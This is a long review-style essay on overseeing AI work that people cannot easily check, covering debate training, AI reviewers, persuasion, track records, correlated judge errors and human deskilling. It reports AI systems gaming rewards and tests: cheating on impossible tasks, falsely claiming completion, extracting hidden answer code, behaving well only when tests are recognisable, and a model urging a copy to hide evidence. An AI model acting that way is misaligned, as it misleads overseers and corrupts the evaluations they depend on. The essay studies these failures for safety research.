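Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and people approve the 60 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After training, it still gets 60 right, but people now approve 25 of the wrong answers. The share of approved answers that are wrong has doubled, from about 14% to 29%. But the approval rate has also risen, from 70% to 85%, and a developer who sees only that figure will think the model has improved.

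*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this when the judge is an AI model. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the right answers but did not use them in this training. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

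The researchers then trained the same model both to write solutions and to criticise them, with a higher reward for criticism when the judge rejected the solution. The judge maintained about the same accuracy for much longer, and the model kept its gains. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the right answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy from falling afterwards. This matters more because a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

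The critic also had to be constrained. In early runs it wrote very long criticisms and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, even as the model's solutions improved. Debate training can work, but so far only when researchers have carefully balanced the two sides, and these experiments had no human judges.

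### AI reviewers in daily use

The most practical experience comes from programming, where companies already use AI to review code. McAleese and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that OpenAI's models caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than the experienced contractors the company paid to review code.

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every code change proposed inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The researchers deliberately let it miss some problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

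The reviewer is clearly useful, but its accuracy is harder to establish, because a programmer may change code after a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on serious problems that people had already confirmed, so the test could not count flaws that everyone had missed. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as the system that writes much of the code, so the two could share blind spots, or the model could learn to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues found no sign so far that this was weakening oversight, but they say there is no clean way to measure it.

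In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment is right when the code isn't theirs. With her own older code, she sometimes thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. Because confirming a flaw can take this much effort, a busy person may dismiss a correct warning. She had also begun to see programmers treat a clean review as proof that code was safe.

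Experts can also notice an AI system's error and still leave their own judgement unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing an AI rating with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct one.

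### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be quite sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

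In a simple case, each patient has one of five possible diseases, and a specialist rules out one of the four that the patient doesn't have, chosen at random. The specialist therefore never rules out a correct diagnosis from the AI system, and has a one in four chance of ruling out a wrong one. This means the system's error rate is about four times the share of its diagnoses that specialists rule out. If they rule out 5%, about 20% are wrong.

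This lets people measure a system on questions that none of them can answer. But estimating an error rate of 20% with the same precision takes nearly five times as many cases as it would with full answers. The method gives an overall error rate but leaves most individual errors unidentified. In the example, specialists would catch only a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. It also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, which nobody has for an epidemic plan.

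### AI systems that out-persuade experts

All of these methods assume that the judge's verdict depends largely on who is right. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have measured how far AI systems can change people's opinions by talking to them. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement again.

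The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against an AI system that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

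The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems write. They answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

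An AI system that can speak to the person judging its work may win approval by making many claims, including false ones that the judge won't notice. The effects on opinion faded from about 13 points to 2 over the following months, but a judge usually gives a verdict straight after reading the argument, when the effect is strongest.

The experiments do not show that people are helpless in a debate between AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions about policies, for which there was no right answer to score, and nobody argued the other side. In a debate, both sides can write equally fast, and each can point out the other's false claims. But Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric still moved verdicts when the other side could reply.

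Limiting how much AI systems may write would help reduce persuasion, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' critic. But a judge assessing a long epidemic plan may need a long explanation. It might be better to let a critic write at any length to a separate team of fact-checkers and show the judge only the claims they have confirmed. No experiment described here has tested this.

### Work that nobody can score

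Assisted judgement has worked best when a critic can point to something the judge can check, such as a passage in a text or an input that makes a program fail. Results are mixed when the judge already has all the evidence and has to decide what it means, and AI judges sometimes do worse with a debate than without one. There is almost no direct evidence on whether assisted judgement works for plans and strategies that nobody can score.

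Breaking a large question into smaller ones may not be enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most current methods assume a person can judge each small part clearly and correctly. In its example, a report on whether the next AI system is scheming, someone might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts could disagree about this as much as about the whole report, and an error there could invalidate the conclusion even if people judged every other part correctly.

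Experts also have to judge criticism from outside their own field. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One wrote, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." An official reading a criticism of an epidemic plan will often be in the same position. She can look for data from earlier school closures to check a claim that families meet more often when schools are closed, but she may have to judge a claim that the public will lose patience after six weeks only by how reasonable it sounds.

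## Whether a good record carries over to work no one can check

An official who cannot judge an epidemic plan herself could still ask how often the AI system that wrote it has been right before. A reliabilist would say she is justified in believing a system that usually gets such things right. But few epidemic plans are ever scored, so the system's record will consist mostly of other work, such as programs that passed their tests. To rely on that record, she has to assume the system does about as well on work nobody can check as on work people have checked.

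### What a clean record establishes

Suppose an AI system completes 300 checked tasks without a failure. If its failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. People can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* tasks without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so it takes about 3,000 checked tasks without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand.

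A 1% bound on the failure rate may not be low enough if one failure could be disastrous. A system that fails on 1% of its tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could be about 2% even after 300 tasks without a noticed failure. If they notice one in ten, it could be about 10%. The record sets no limit on the rate of failures that graders never notice.

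Most importantly, the checked tasks have to come from the same source as the tasks people will rely on. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), testers can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as those they tested, but it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Suppose 95% of a system's work is easy to grade and the other 5% is strategy that nobody can grade. If the system never failed on the gradable work but failed half the time on strategy, it would have a perfect record, even after people graded another 3,000 programs.

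There is some reason to expect AI systems to behave worse on harder work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own tests on programming tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people could catch these false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. They would not have that advantage when judging a strategy that might or might not be sound.

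### Tests that a system can recognise

A record is also misleading if the system behaves differently when people are testing it. *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who kept passing drug tests while doping.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a system would pass every recognisable test, and so would an honest one, so her estimate should stay at 10% whether the system passes 300 of these tests or 300,000. But if such a system mistakes 1% of the tests for real use, and visibly misbehaves each time, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. Developers can therefore learn a lot from a few tests that are very hard to recognise.

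*Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need AI systems to turn down real opportunities to do catastrophic harm, but they cannot safely test this with real opportunities. They have to use fake ones, and a capable system may notice that they are fake.

A system can also spoil its record by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried in June to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

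| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating would have counted as success.

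METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed such things and reported them. It would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record for the next model could thus be good news or bad news, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out which. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

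### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers what could go wrong even if AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI agents research how to align the next, more capable system. The agents and their human colleagues combine the results to estimate the probability that the new system is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer has the new system work on its successor.

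This estimate requires judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too, but they usually correct them. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory led them to drop the idea. But a developer that wrongly concludes its next system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

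People make errors in safety research as well, but the paper gives four reasons why errors by AI agents may be harder to catch:

- Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
- AI agents can make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers may not look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
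- The arguments for a very advanced system's safety may use concepts that people cannot follow.
- Agents that share training data, methods and even the same internal parameters are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers can spot 90 of the wrong ones. If training the agents to win reviewers' approval removes exactly those 90 errors, only ten remain. But reviewers now find nothing wrong, just as they would if all 1,000 results were right, so they cannot tell how many errors are left.

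The paper supports its four reasons with arguments and examples, but does not measure how often AI errors get past reviewers compared with human errors. Some differences favour AI agents. A developer can record everything an agent does, though the records help only if someone knows what to look for in them. A developer can also run the same experiment again with a small change. Neither is practical with a human researcher.

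### Checkers with the same blind spots

One way to catch hidden errors is to use several checkers. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of errors escape all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same errors, 10% escape, and the second and third checkers catch nothing the first missed.

Real checkers are likely to fall somewhere in between. If half of what each checker misses comes from a shared blind spot and the other half is independent, about 5% of errors escape all three, 50 times as many as with fully independent checkers. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because they all miss the errors in the shared blind spot.

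Researchers have found that AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate overall. Better models may therefore give less protection against each other's mistakes than their scores suggest.

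Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on questions about whether one statement follows from another, and together they did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge.

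A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. Giving weak models an equal vote may explain part of the shortfall. Still, people who knew only how the models had voted could not have picked out the questions where the minority was right.

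Evidence can be correlated in the same way as judges. Suppose an official starts out thinking that a new system is as likely to be scheming as not. She then reads ten studies, each with a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same questionable assumption about how AI systems work, they may be worth little more than one study, which would put the odds at only about 2 to 1. She could reach the wrong conclusion even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that agents can produce far more studies than people can, which makes such connections harder to find.

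People can reduce the problem by combining AI models with human experts and experiments, which are less likely to share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues also advise choosing a voting method by testing the options on examples with trusted answers. Here too, people have to assume that the pattern of errors on those examples carries over to new ones.

### Passing the work on in small steps

The plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* draws partly on a proposal by Joshua Clymer, a more optimistic AI safety researcher. Clymer thinks developers should hand their remaining safety work to AI systems once these are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they would replace. The systems do not have to be perfect, since human researchers also make mistakes, leak secrets and seek their colleagues' approval.

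Clymer argues that people can rely on a record because behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks. If a system has behaved well on tasks much like the next one, it would be odd for its behaviour to change suddenly, unless it had been faking good behaviour. He therefore thinks that people's main job is to rule out faking, and that each new task should be only slightly harder than the ones before.

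Suppose people have tested a system on projects that would take a person a month. That system helps them test a successor on two-month projects, the successor helps them test another on four-month projects, and so on. After seven doublings, the projects would take a person more than ten years. As with a chain of overseers, every step has to preserve good judgement, and even if each has a 95% chance of doing so, all seven succeed only about 70% of the time. Clymer answers, much as Greenblatt and Stastny do with their basin, that a system that is still mostly sound may repair small faults before the next step, though he says he does not know whether this would happen in practice.

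One critic replied that a system could fail at a new task even if it had never faked its good behavior. A musician who is sincerely kind and well behaved in everyday life could still make terrible decisions if someone put her in charge of the economy, because that job needs skills that nobody had tested.

Others asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train a system to produce good ones. Clymer answers that people can judge how a system reasons, for instance whether it changes its mind in response to evidence as a very reasonable person would. This test is useful, and people can apply it without knowing the right conclusion. But people judge reasoning partly by how persuasive it sounds, so the test is weaker for systems that are good at persuasion.

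### Weak teachers and strong students

A 2023 experiment gives some support to the idea that a system can outperform the people who train it. Burns and co-authors used a weak AI model in place of the human teacher. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The stronger model could have copied the mistakes, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

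To measure how well a strong model learns from a weak teacher's labels, researchers also train the strong model on correct answers. For example, the weak teacher might score 60%, while the strong model scores 80% when trained on the teacher's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers. Training on the teacher's labels has then recovered two thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. The strong model may outperform its teacher because it already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only have to indicate which task it should do.

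The effect has limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites a large study from 2025 in which giving the student more of the teacher's labels eventually made the advantage collapse, even when the student was much more capable. This may be because a student that sees enough labels starts to learn the teacher's mistakes along with the task.

People's mistakes about strategy may also be easier for a strong model to learn than a weak model's mistakes. When a teacher's errors are scattered, the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels may be the truth, but if people consistently prefer plans that sound confident, the simplest pattern may be that preference. Researchers also needed the correct answers to measure how much of the gap the strong model had recovered.

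In 2026, Wen and co-authors had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers who had worked under limits. Those agents also had a score to aim for.

### AI agents with a score to aim for

The best recent evidence that AI agents can do safety research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified any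 method that clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is evidence that the improvement carried over. The researchers got this result by having the agents improve on three to five different tests at once. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

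Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven faults. For each fault, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy ones. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so agents can be very useful for generating methods that people then refine.

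In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%; the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is a small example of a weaker system helping to align a stronger one, though only for the ten faults the audit covered.

Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from flagged attempts, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. People had chosen the faults and the tests, so the agents never had to decide what counted as success.

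### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents do have to decide. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

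The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It also drew conclusions its evidence could not support. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

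The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so the problem was poor judgement.

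Anthropic's study and the one by Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so together they come close to a direct test of whether a good record carries over. The model did not write a good paper in either attempt, though someone who knew only that it had beaten experienced researchers on seven scored problems could easily have expected it to. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies organised their agents differently. Kirgis and colleagues also tested only two questions, and their graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI system had written the papers. However, a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

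Experts could not reliably predict what would carry over either. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

The experiment gives less support to the fear that AI errors will escape review, because the graders found them easily. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and hardly anyone who receives an AI system's plan for a new epidemic will have done that.

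### Grading hard work later

Kirgis and colleagues' method can narrow the gap between checked and unchecked work by testing a system on hard questions that experts have already answered in private. Developers could also leave several years of a field's research out of a system's training and ask it to reach the same results. Both kinds of test are expensive, so people can run only a few.

People can also score a system's forecasts once the forecast dates have passed. A system could build a record on forecasts of hospital admissions, which would resemble epidemic planning much more closely than a record on programming does. That record still wouldn't show how good the system's plans are, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan.

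Forecasts about the same events also tend to fail together. If a new variant of the virus appears, hundreds of forecasts for that winter could be wrong at once. Even if the average correlation between failures is only 0.05, the formula for judges implies that 300 forecasts are worth about 19 independent ones. If none of them failed, the official could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 15%, rather than below 1%. The official could learn more from 30 forecasts about different diseases, in different countries and years, than from 300 about a single winter.

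## Whether reliance weakens the judgement it depends on

People need skill of their own to check an AI system's answers, score its record or weigh a critic's objections. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can weaken such skill. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases but no longer does the routine work that would have kept them in practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, which their successors would never do.

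A health official whose AI system drafts her epidemic plans is in a similar position. She has to step in when a plan is wrong, which takes more skill than drafting an ordinary one, and she drafts fewer plans herself. Four different things could stop her from catching a bad plan:

- She accepts it although she knows enough to see the fault. Psychologists call this automation bias.
- She could once have seen the fault but has lost the ability.
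- She never learned to see such faults, because an AI system has drafted every plan since she started the job.
- She wrongly believes that she can still judge plans, so she does not ask for help.

Deskilling covers both losing an ability and never acquiring it. Distinguishing the four problems is useful because they need different remedies. An inattentive official can improve the same day, but one who never learned the skill may need years of training.

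### Accepting wrong advice

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers still had the skill to look up a case but did not use it.

In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were right. When the chatbot was right, people who had it did better than people without it. When it was wrong, they did worse, so some of them must have accepted wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved alone. This happened within a single session, too soon for anyone to have lost the ability to reason.

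Measuring this effect requires counting both the wrong answers people accept from an AI system and the right ones they reject. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two people each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts exactly the 80 right ones. The other rejects 20 at random, and so accepts about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the system equally often, but only the first is using any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that counted both kinds of error. Most asked for people's own answers before showing them the AI system's, so that researchers could see who had switched. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, so the results provide little evidence about experts.

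### Doctors who work with and without AI

Direct evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors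 found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera. That time can strongly affect what doctors find, and it may have fallen as they became busier.

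The colonoscopies that doctors did with AI give another reason for caution, because they found adenomas in only 25.3% of them. A trial of the same device had shown that it raises detection by about a fifth, so the figure should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. It could have been the workload, the mix of patients, or doctors concentrating less even when they had help.

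A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before the doctors had AI, some while they used it, and some after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

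| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after AI were almost the same. The confidence intervals for both groups rule out a decline as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies measured different things. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

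Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore be temporary. This fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that doctors who are used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. To rule out the passage of time as a cause, they also write that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, but this counts against a real loss of skill too.

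The Polish doctors also kept practising without AI, doing almost half of the later colonoscopies that way. If the decline was real, it looks more like a lapse in attention than a lost ability. That distinction doesn't help a patient whose adenoma was missed, but a doctor may recover much sooner from a lapse in attention. Testing Bainbridge's argument properly would require following doctors through years of constant AI use, which neither study did.

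### Skills that people never acquire

Learning is easier to study, because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers use a software library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. These are the skills a person needs to check code that an AI system has written. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster on average. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result was not one his employer would have hoped for.)

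Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
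| Began by asking questions, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

Handing over the whole task saved less than five minutes compared with having the assistant write the code and then studying it. But each group had only a handful of people, and they chose how to use the assistant. Curious people might both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they have.

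*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and co-authors, describes a trial in a Turkish high school that compared three ways of practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the third with a version that gave hints and held back the answers. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but its users later did 17% worse than the textbook group in an exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the textbook group in the exam.

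Withholding the answers therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm, though Fan notes that the trial does not establish this. The hints also produced no clear gain in learning. Students who received them more than doubled their practice scores but ended up knowing about as much mathematics as students who had used a textbook.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let some of their 211 participants use an AI assistant while studying, then tested everyone without it. The AI users scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, about a quarter of what the others had learned from the study session. They were still ahead a week later, by a smaller margin. The effect remained after excluding participants who broke the test's rules. The gains were largest among people who had the assistant explain concepts,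 while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. When beginners later had to change programs by hand, those who had used an AI code generator scored 66% and the others scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks. Fan describes one with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Records from learning platforms cover longer periods but can't show causes as clearly. After ChatGPT came out, students on one platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They then did better in unsupervised tests and worse in supervised ones.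 *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of major programming contests, where competitors have to work without AI.

Fan concludes that results range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, and that they seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. No experiment has randomly assigned people to think or not to think. Researchers can assign a tool, but people still decide how to use it. Fan also finds no evidence that would justify claiming that whole populations are harmed or helped.

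### Misjudging one's own ability

Success with an AI system's help is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. The Turkish students' practice scores overstated how well they would do in the exam. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI also overstated how well they did after losing access to it. Without AI, those who had previously asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though this may be because weaker players asked for help more often.

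People who earn misleading scores with AI do not always become overconfident, but using AI makes it harder for them to tell what they know. In Contractor and Reyes' study, participants who used AI scored higher on the test than the others but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. They may have discounted their success too much because they knew they had help.

Confidence in the AI system may also matter. In 2025, Lee and co-authors surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 examples of how they used generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. As Shen and Tamkin point out, surveys like this may not capture cause and effect. Workers may sensibly put less thought into tasks that the system does well. They were also reporting on their own thinking,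 and people who have stopped noticing problems cannot report them.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory answer makes people a little more willing to accept the next one unchecked. Serious failures may be too rare to correct this, and the gap may first show up when the stakes are high. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the concept but have not measured it.

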